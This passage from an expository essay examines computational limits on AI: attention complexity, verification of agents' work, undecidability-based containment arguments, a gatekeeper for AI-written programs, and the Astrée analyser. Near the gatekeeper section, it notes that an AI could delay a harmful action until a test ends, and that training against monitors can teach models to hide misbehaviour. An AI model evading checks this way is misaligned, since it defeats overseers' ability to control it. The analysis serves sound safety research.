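|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
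| 100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 400 million |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 1 billion | 4 trillion |

The model therefore performs more than enough operations to multiply, by the paper's own measure. It may still multiply badly, but not because of the time bound.

The schoolbook method is also not the fastest. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 steps. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the same blog, reports that a true lower bound followed in November, when OpenAI proved that any circuit using only the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

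Sikka and Sikka also list the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in about n³ steps. Many researchers believed that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 3. Anthropic has since found an algorithm that takes about n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers, as Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The gain is tiny, but it shows why a known algorithm's running time should not be treated as a lower bound.

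In the third example, an agent has to verify that a proposed route is the shortest way for a salesperson to visit n cities and return home. Sikka and Sikka compare that route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities (they round this to 10¹⁷). A well-known exact method needs far fewer steps. For each set of cities and each possible last stop, it stores only the shortest way to visit that set and end there. This takes about n²·2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

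### Checking can be easier than solving

Sikka and Sikka conclude from the route example that agents cannot, in general, verify one another's work, because verification is "often harder than the task itself". Checking that a route is the shortest is harder than finding some route, but it should be compared with finding the shortest route. Any agent that can find the shortest route can check a proposed one by solving the problem again and comparing the lengths.

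For many tasks, checking is much easier than solving. Suppose an agent claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. A checker can choose a random list x of zeros and ones, compute B·x, then A·(B·x), and compare the result with C·x. This takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, each trial has at least a one-half chance of exposing the error, so 20 independent trials would all miss it less than once in a million times. For n = 1,000, the 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method of computing the product. This method is a counterexample to Sikka and Sikka's claim that checking a task of cubic complexity would in general need at least cubic time.

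### Longer outputs and tools

The N²·d figure covers one pass over a fixed text. A model that writes T tokens after a prompt of N tokens performs roughly (N + T)²·d attention operations in total, if it stores its intermediate results. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 99,000 tokens of reasoning, this is 10,000 times as many operations as for the prompt alone. The written tokens also act as a memory, so the model can divide a long calculation into small steps.

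William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that idealised transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. These include problems that need n³ or even n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of length n. The proof shows that suitable transformers exist, but not that training will produce them.

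Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same base operation, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that operation provides. But a model may be able to divide the step into smaller ones. Their other reason is that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks, which is correct for tasks of exponential length. They cite Apple's experiments with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, in which reasoning models failed as the puzzle grew. Its solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or more than a million for 20. But an operator can raise a token budget, and a short script can print all the moves.

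Agents routinely run such scripts. Theorem 1 covers agents, but its proof counts only the model's own operations. Landymore reports that Vishal Sikka conceded the point to Wired, saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

The hierarchy theorem does imply a weaker claim. If we limit the total number of steps an agent and all its tools may take, it cannot solve some solvable problems within that limit. This is true of every computer, and it also restricts any checker that must always be right and finish within a time limit.

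### Two long tasks from 2026

A realistic software project can show whether agents can do long tasks and find one another's mistakes. It cannot test Theorem 1 directly, because nobody knows how the number of steps in such a project grows with the length of its description. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, writing for Bun (2026), says the reason was a long series of crashes and memory leaks of a kind that Rust helps prevent. He also discloses that Anthropic owns Bun.

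The Russian news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) summarises Sumner's figures. The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. The translated code then passed the entire old test suite on six platforms. The team later found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port but no longer did, and says it has fixed them. The reviewing agents and the tests therefore missed some errors, but the agents still produced a usable program.

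*How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) was sceptical. At the end of July the Rust version was still unreleased, and the number of unmerged changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. On August 20, Bun (2026) released the Rust version as Bun 1.4. It passes 1,517 more of the tests in Node.js's test suite than version 1.3. Bun aims to replace Node.js but is still not fully compatible with it.

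The other task was mathematical. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on October 16, an internal Claude model found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, without human input after writing 14 million tokens. The algorithm disproved an assumption behind many lower bounds, including one for attention.

### Limits that depend on unproved assumptions

The proofs of the undecidability of halting and the time hierarchy theorem use no unproved assumptions. Strong lower bounds for particular useful tasks are much harder to prove. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers lacked the tools to prove them and relied on assumptions instead. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought computer scientists would probably not disprove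 them soon.

The best-known assumption is that P differs from NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If they differ, no polynomial-time program can always tell whether a salesperson's route is the shortest. Xu and colleagues rely on the same assumption for some of the tasks on which they expect models to hallucinate. The assumption was still unproved in December 2026, so these errors are guaranteed only if it is true, and even then only on some inputs.

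The Exponential Time Hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed positive c. Under the strong version, SETH, no algorithm can do much better than 2ⁿ as the conditions include more variables.

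OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted SETH. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is at most a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). The factor after n shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it equals 1 at n = 65,536 and is still one half at n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of two versions just tries every choice unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so although the refutation changes what researchers can prove, it doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT faster in practice.

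A bound may still be true even if the assumption behind it fails. For example, Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not improve on the best known methods for the traveling salesperson problem, which still take about 2ⁿ steps.

| Claimed limit | What it rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program decides halting for all programs | Diagonal argument | Proved |
| Some problems need more than n² time | Diagonal argument with a clock | Proved |
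| No polynomial-time program can always tell whether a route is the shortest | P differs from NP | Open |
| 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Attention needs about N² time | SETH | Open, without its former support |

Sikka and Sikka's source for the running time of attention is the paper that proved the last bound, *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* by Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022). It proved that attention takes quadratic time "unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false". The proof starts from a problem about two collections, each containing n lists of zeros and ones. The task is to determine whether a list from the first collection and a list from the second both have ones in at least t of the same positions. SETH implies that this takes nearly n² steps when the lists are long enough.

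In the simplest case, the lists are the input to an attention step whose output for each a is the sum, over all b, of e^(C × number of ones a and b have in common). If no pair reaches t, every output is at most n × e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, at least one output is at least e^(Ct). With C = 2 ln n, the second value is n times the first, so the outputs show whether such a pair exists. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore solve the list problem much faster too. This reasoning is still correct, but without SETH there is no longer a proof that the list problem is hard. The same applies to the lower bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), which also assume SETH.

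Sikka and Sikka's argument doesn't depend on this lower bound, although they cite the paper that contains it. They use N²·d as an upper limit on how much a model computes in one pass, which follows from counting the operations of the standard method.

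## Theorems on deciding in advance whether an AI will do harm

Undecidability also limits what people can find out about an AI system before they run it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will harm humans. They concluded that total containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible. Other papers draw similar conclusions about AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend.

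### A program that does harm if another program halts

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm humans when its input is D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Control(R, D) runs R if the answer is no and blocks it if the answer is yes. To show that Harm cannot exist, they define a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

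```
haltharm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The proof assumes that T has no contact with the outside world, so the first line cannot hurt anyone. The program therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. If Harm worked for every program and input, we could use it to decide the halting problem. It is the same as the proof of Rice's theorem, except that a harmful action replaces the program g.

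The theorem rules out only a Control function that blocks every harmful run and no harmless one. A Control function that never runs anything would still block every harmful run. Alfonseca and colleagues mention total isolation and object that it would forgo the benefits of the AI. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the benefits lost to false alarms, and the theorem doesn't establish how large that loss must be. They also state that, in the best case, we must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful, but a checker can instead miss no harmful runs and abstain on the hard cases.

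In this example, a monitor could prevent the harm without predicting it, by letting the program run and stopping it when it reaches the second line. This works only if the monitor can recognise a harmful action before it takes effect, which is easy for a labelled instruction and may be very hard for a persuasive email.

To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language contains an operation that harms humans. These assumptions aren't enough to make Harm undecidable. An interpreter that runs each program in isolation and then prints "done" can simulate every Turing machine, and its language may contain a harmful operation, but it never uses that operation, so the right answer to Harm is always no. The question becomes undecidable only if the system's harmful actions can depend on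 the outcome of arbitrary computations, as they do in `haltharm`.

### The case for pessimism

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the AI control problem has no solution, and that we can hope for safer AI but not perfectly safe AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control simpler systems. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but holds that partial safety is not enough for a system that could end humanity. If he is right, a checker that misses even a few violations is not acceptable for such a system, even if it is otherwise useful.

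Undecidability alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because a sound checker is still possible, and it would provide perfect safety but reduce usefulness. Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. That isn't a yes-or-no question about programs, so no undecidability theorem answers it directly. Even if control fails in the worst case, people might still be able to control the AI systems they actually build.

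*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as an update rule that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. For a large class of these rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next version has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because any adequate supervisor would be equally hard to verify.

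The inference fails because the theorem is about all programs at once, which does not rule out a certificate for one system. Suppose a program is "safe" if it returns 0 on input 0, and an update rule adds 2 to the program's answer on input 1. If the old answer on input 1 was even, the rule leaves the answer on input 0 alone. If it was odd, the new version loops forever on input 0. This rule satisfies the theorem's conditions, including the requirement that it make some safe program unsafe. If the first program returns 0 on both inputs, its later versions return 2, 4, 6 and so on for input 1, so the system never stops changing. But these numbers are all even, so every version still returns 0 on input 0, which proves in advance that all of them are safe.

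The argument about supervisors has a similar gap because it assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself, which a checker doesn't need to do. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can in principle certify any single fixed, finite system, and that the theorem on updates may not apply if engineers permit only a small, fixed set of changes.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that proving a system has no harmful inputs is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P equals NP. Proving a system unsafe takes only one harmful input. The result requires safety on every possible input and assumes an architecture flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs. It therefore concerns the hardest systems to check that the architecture can represent, and a trained system may be much easier to check.

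Yao also claims that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. He argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, yet teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only such a list could supply. The same argument would imply that machine learning cannot be used to recognise cats, which it can. The argument shows at most that examples alone don't guarantee correct behaviour in every case. Some safety rules, such as never deleting a certain file, are also easy to state in full.

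### Particular programs and systems that must halt

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, after press reports had presented the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues as a refutation of AI safety. According to the response, the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, we can easily predict the behavior of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

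This reply isn't enough by itself, because `haltharm` is also one particular program and, as with undecidable.c, no analyser can be right about all its inputs. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. This restriction would make AI agents that write and run new code all day much less useful. A less restrictive option is to let the agent run any code in isolation, as the interpreter above does, and check only the output. CSER also warns that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

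Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a way of building systems that avoids the theorem. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and suggest starting with a finite set of components and operations proven to have the desired property. If every operation preserves the property, every system built from this set has it, and there are infinitely many such systems. Their main requirement is that the system always halts. A neural network that processes its input in a fixed number of layers meets this requirement. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, although this is infeasible for any realistic L.

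Their more practical proposal is a filter. It needs a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each pair of an input and an output:

```
safe_model(input):
    output = model(input)
    if judge(input, output) = accept, return output
    otherwise, return a fallback that the judge accepts
```

By construction, `safe_model` never returns anything that the judge rejects, whatever the model does. But the model has to halt, because the judge cannot check an output that never arrives. This is a problem for agents, which call a model repeatedly and may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward scheme that penalizes the system more the longer it runs. The second method is weaker because it assumes that the system pursues the reward its designers chose, which is part of what they were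 trying to guarantee.

Melo and colleagues overstate what halting achieves when they write that it also makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true if there are only finitely many possible inputs, but Rice's result about programs that always halt shows that it can fail when inputs may have any length. Melo and colleagues do state plainly that guaranteeing halting does not guarantee alignment. They also identify the judge as the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time may accept a series of answers that look harmless but are dangerous in combination.

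### What counts as harm

Each of these arguments depends on which systems it covers and on what it counts as harm.

| Work | Systems | Harm or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Every program with every input | Executing an explicit harmful operation |
| Yampolskiy | A superintelligence that improves itself | Humanity losing safe control |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Every program under a given update rule | Lacking a chosen property of what programs compute |
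| Yao | Everything a very flexible architecture can represent | A harm score above zero for some output |
| Melo and colleagues | Systems that always halt | A pair of input and output that the judge rejects |

Yao's score depends only on the output, so it rates "yes" as equally harmful whether the question is "Is Paris in France?" or "Can I mix these two cleaning products?". The judge of Melo and colleagues also takes the question as input, so it can rate the two answers differently, but someone still has to write the judge.

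Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that anyone can decide in advance whether an AI will do harm. Human values differ between people, change over time, and may change because of AI. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer architecture in 2000. By the standards of the time, this would have been what its developers wanted. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, a definition based on consequences would make the same act misaligned in retrospect. Under that definition, no analysis of the program's text could have settled in 2000 whether the act was aligned, even with unlimited time, because the answer depended on later events. This obstacle is separate from undecidability, so restricting the programming language would not remove it.

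Großmann also uses the undecidability and hardness results. Großmann concedes that they describe the worst case, but defends this standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That defense is fair when the guarantee has to cover every system, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a guarantee about one system and one precise rule.

### A gatekeeper for AI-written programs

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle sets aside the problem of defining harm by treating it as a single specified operation, called opening the safe. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never opens the safe, however long it runs.

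The gatekeeper may use two rulebooks, one for programs it allows and one for programs it forbids. Every entry must have a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a computer can check in finite time. A set of programs has an exact rulebook of this kind if and only if membership in the set is confirmable. An algorithm can confirm that a program belongs to the set by trying possible certificates one by one until it finds a valid one.

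Unsafe programs are confirmable because a certificate can give the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for that many steps in isolation. A version of the `haltharm` construction shows that safe programs are not confirmable. For any machine and input, we can write a program that simulates the machine on that input and opens the safe if the simulation halts. This program is safe exactly when the machine runs forever. If a rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one, we could use it to confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, which is impossible.

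Two other rules are harder still, because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. One is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a value and the other has not, the second run may still publish it or may never do so. The other rule requires the program to eventually answer every request. Compliance can't be confirmed because no finite record covers all possible requests, and violation can't be confirmed because an unanswered request might still be answered later.

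For rules about visible behaviour, Pérez-Acle proves that compliance can be confirmed exactly when two conditions both hold: a finite record can establish it permanently, and an algorithm can list the records that do so. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is such a rule, because nothing the program does later can change the order of those events. "Never opens the safe" is not, because the program could still open the safe after any finite record ends. People who write rules for AI systems can sometimes choose the first kind, but many of the requirements they care about are prohibitions.

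### A safe program that nobody can certify yet

Here is a short program that is easy to understand but hard to classify:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026, though earlier searches had found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program passed every one of Pérez-Acle's tests, which ranged from 10 to 1,000,000 steps. A similar program for the false claim that every square is less than one million failed at step 1,001.

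According to Pérez-Acle, no rulebook can certify the Goldbach program until someone proves the conjecture. A rulebook could, however, list the program as safe without a proof. That rulebook would be sound if the conjecture were true, but nobody would know whether it was sound.

### The program that each rulebook omits

For any sound rulebook of allowed programs, we can write down a safe program that it leaves out:

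```
q:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if the rulebook accepts c as a certificate
        that q is safe, open the safe
```

A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, shows that a program can refer to its own text in this way. If the rulebook had a certificate for q, q would find it and open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q. Then q searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is a safe program that the rulebook does not certify.

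Program q consists of the rulebook's checking program plus a wrapper of roughly constant length. Pérez-Acle built a version of q for each of four simple certifiers. The certifiers had 64 to 409 characters of code, and the wrapper added 938 to 949. None of the certifiers accepted the version built for it, and none of the four versions opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

If the rulebook is sound, the argument above proves that q is safe, so we can add q to the rulebook. But the longer rulebook omits another safe program, and the process never ends. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. We can't tell from this how useful a rulebook is, because the omitted programs could all be ones that nobody would ever want to run.

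### What a time limit changes

Suppose that the gatekeeper stops every program after T steps. The question is now whether the program opens the safe within T steps, and the gatekeeper can decide this by running the program in isolation for T steps. A gatekeeper that reads the code might hope to be faster, but the following program defeats any checker that is always faster:

```
d:
    run the checker on the text of d with time limit T
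    if it says "safe", open the safe
    otherwise, stop
```

Any answer that comes early enough is wrong because d then does the opposite, as in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long on d that d has no time left to act on the answer. On an ordinary computer, the checker needs at least a fixed fraction of T. Program d is also very short, since doubling T adds only about one bit to its length.

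In the worst case, a check that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. Pérez-Acle shows by a similar argument that no method that is always right can use much less memory than the programs it judges.

He also tried eight checkers on programs of this kind, with eight time limits T from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for all T steps was always right. The other seven either simulated it for half the time or for √T steps, searched its text for the forbidden operation, judged it by its length, flipped a coin, or always gave the same answer. At every time limit, each of these seven was wrong about the program written against it.

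### A list between "must" and "may"

A gatekeeper rarely has to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that it must admit, O, from all those that it may admit, P, which are the safe ones. It needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

He calls such a set a separator. A gatekeeper that always gives a verdict can do its job exactly when some separator is decidable. If it may leave some programs waiting forever, a confirmable separator is enough. When O equals P, the only separator is P, and the earlier theorem applies. When O is smaller, the task may be easy. For example, if the only programs the gatekeeper has to admit are two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise them by their text.

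Under the theorem, the difficult part is choosing O. Someone has to identify the programs users need, then find a checkable set that includes them. The Linux kernel does something similar for small extension programs, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe. If the verifier rejects a safe program, the user has to rewrite it.

Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a very crude separator rejects. He listed all machines with three, four and five states and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden operation at all. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The safe machines it rejected contained the forbidden operation but never reached it. A better rule could avoid these rejections, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

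### How often random programs cause trouble

To measure how often a fast checker fails on programs that were not written to defeat it, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, or 2.2 million in total. The programs could do simple arithmetic on three registers, jump, publish values, return, and perform the forbidden operation, which was opening the safe. The checker ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not opened the safe by then. Pérez-Acle established the right answers by proof, for example by showing that a program halted or returned to an earlier state, and excluded the programs he could not resolve.

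Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The next table gives the share of unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test wrongly passed.

| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs missed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The share missed by an 8-step test rose steadily from 0% at program length 4 to 30.2% at length 24. Longer programs can take longer to reach the forbidden operation, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all lengths.

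The miss rate is more informative here than overall accuracy, because a checker that passed every program would classify 98.4% of these programs correctly and still miss every unsafe one.

For confidentiality, longer tests did not remove all the errors. From 64 steps upwards, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the false alarms at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. In every case, the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

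Sound checkers also did well on simple programs. Pérez-Acle's certificate methods certified for safety 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a smaller version of the language, and were never wrong.

### From random programs to AI-written ones

These experiments show that undecidability doesn't make most programs hard to check. In this sample, a short run was nearly always enough, and the hard cases were programs designed to be hard.

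The specific numbers do not carry over to programs written by an AI, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. The share of unsafe programs depends on how often the random generator chose the forbidden operation and where it put it. The 128-step test also succeeded partly because none of the constants was larger than 7. In one of Pérez-Acle's templates, the program counts down from d and performs the forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. With d = 7, that is step 17, but with d = 63 it is step 129, just after the test has ended.

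People and AI systems often write programs with large constants, usually for innocent reasons. A script that deletes old files once a month may run for weeks before it deletes the wrong one. To estimate how often a test misses such errors, we would need a reliably labeled sample of programs that an AI wrote for real tasks.

Even that estimate would hold only while the programs came from the same source. An AI trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper could make the program wait until the test was over, and would not need a diagonal argument to do so. Training could produce the same behaviour even if the AI had not planned it. If developers reward a model whenever its programs pass the test, they also reward violations that come too late for the test to catch. Großmann cites work from 2025 which found that training models against monitors of their reasoning can encourage them to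 hide misbehaviour.

A sound separator avoids this weakness because it admits no unsafe program, no matter who wrote it or why. If the programs come from a different source, only the number of safe ones it rejects can change.

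## Astrée: proving that flight software has no run-time errors

Astrée is an analyser that reads a C program and lists every place where a run-time error, such as a division by zero, might occur. Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing it in November 2001, and Airbus uses it on flight-control software. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every C program whether such an error can happen. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, from the École Normale Supérieure, explains that the designers chose to make Astrée sound, meaning that it never misses a possible run-time error, and to accept occasional false alarms, which were difficult to keep rare.

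### Computing with sets of values

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in *Abstract interpretation* (1977) for approximating what programs do. A running program stores one value for each variable, while an abstract interpreter stores a set containing every value the variable could have at a given point in the program, in any run. The set may also include values that never occur. If the set for a divisor doesn't contain 0, the division is safe in every run. If it does, the analyser raises an alarm, because it can't determine whether 0 is a real possibility or one of the extra values.

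Intervals are the simplest sets to use. If x is in [0, 10] and y is in [2, 3], then x + y is in [2, 13] and x − y is in [−3, 8]. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results, so [1, 2] and [5, 6] become [1, 6], although the value can't be 3 or 4. Some verifiers for neural networks use the same arithmetic.

### A loop that counts to 100

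Loops are harder because the analyser doesn't know in advance how many times they will run. Here is a simple one, in which x is a whole number:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
```

The analyser needs an interval that contains x at the loop test, however many times the loop has run. It starts with [0, 0]. One pass adds the value 1, which gives [0, 1], and the next pass gives [0, 2]. The interval would stop growing after 100 passes, but this method would take far too long on a loop with a billion passes and would never finish on some loops. The analyser therefore uses widening, which sets any bound that is still changing to infinity.

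| Step | Interval for x |
|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] |
| After one pass | [0, 1] |
| After two passes | [0, 2] |
| Widening | [0, ∞] |
| Narrowing | [0, 100] |
| After the loop | [100, 100] |

The analyser checks the guess [0, ∞] by running the loop body on it once. Only values below 100 enter the body, so the body receives [0, 99] and returns [1, 100]. Together with the initial 0, this gives [0, 100]. That range lies inside [0, ∞], so no further pass can produce a value outside the guess, and the guess is sound.

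Narrowing then replaces the infinite bound with the 100 just computed. Another pass gives [0, 100] again, so the analyser can stop. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, and the only such value in [0, 100] is 100. The analyser has proved that x equals 100 after the loop, and it would take the same number of steps if the limit were a billion.

*Exercises on Range Analysis with Widening/Narrowing, with Solutions*, from a university course by Sutre, contains a nearly identical loop followed by a check that x is below 150. After widening alone, the computed range for x is 101 upwards, so the analyser would raise a false alarm. Narrowing reduces the range to the single value 101, which removes the alarm.

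### A division that can never fail

Narrowing doesn't remove every false alarm. Suppose x is in [0, 100] and the program computes 1/(x − x + 1). The divisor is always 1, but interval subtraction allows the two occurrences of x to have different values. It gives x − x the range from 0 − 100 to 100 − 0, which is [−100, 100]. Adding 1 gives [−99, 101], which contains 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

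Automatically generated programs contain code such as setting Z to X and then Y to X − Z, an example Cousot, Cousot and colleagues give in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*. Astrée records the expression last assigned to each variable, so it can determine that Y is 0. It also simplifies arithmetic expressions before computing their ranges. For x in [0, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives x − 0.2x the range [−0.2, 1], but Astrée rewrites the expression as 0.8x and gets [0, 0.8].

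Simplifying expressions can make an analyser unsound, because computers round fractional numbers. École Normale Supérieure's page gives a short program that adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same number, and prints the difference between the two results. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. Astrée therefore adds the largest possible rounding error to each simplified expression.

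### What Airbus needed

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, software translates the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. According to slides by Cousot (2007), the main flight-control program grew from 130,000 lines in the first version for the Airbus A340 to 250,000 in the second and a million for the A380. Mauborgne recalls in *ASTRÉE* that Airbus had no formal specification for an analyser to check, and could neither hire highly educated experts nor investigate many false alarms.

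Astrée handles the missing specification by checking rules that apply to any C program. It looks for divisions by zero, array accesses out of bounds and arithmetic overflows, meaning results too large for the variable that stores them. It also checks programming guidelines, which may require, for example, that a 16-bit number stay between −32,768 and 32,767 even if the processor handles overflow predictably. Users can add their own assertions.

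The programs themselves are unusually regular. A tool generates most of the C code from block diagrams drawn by control engineers, and every program has the same overall form:

```
set the initial values
loop forever:
    read the inputs
    compute the outputs
    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

### From 1,200 alarms to none

In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues estimated that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines gave false alarms, examining those alarms by hand would take several person-years. They developed Astrée on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that any alarms were false. They traced an alarm to where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser, and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or hundreds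 of alarms, because if the analyser computes too wide a range of values for one variable, the ranges it derives from that one are too wide as well.

Their main test program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. Their original analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it, and the improved one raised 11, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003, Astrée proved the A340's primary flight-control software free of run-time errors with no false alarms. By 2005, Cousot and colleagues had reported the same result for three programs of up to 400,000 lines.

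| Stage | Lines | Running time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial analyser | 132,000 | not given | 1,200 |
| Blanchet and colleagues, 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 11 |
| A340, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 |
| Cousot and colleagues, 2005 | 70,000 | 46 min | 0 |
| | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 0 |
| | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 0 |

One improvement was to widen bounds in steps. Suppose that x starts at 0 and each pass of a loop replaces it with 0.9x + 35. The value approaches 350 and never exceeds it. Ordinary widening raises the upper bound to infinity, and narrowing can't lower it because 0.9 × ∞ + 35 is still infinite. Astrée instead raises the bound through a list of thresholds, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The first pass gives 35, so the bound becomes 100. From 100, the next pass gives 125, so the bound becomes 1,000. From 1,000, a pass gives only 935, so the bound holds. A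 bound of 1,000 is almost three times too high, but it is enough to prove that x doesn't overflow.

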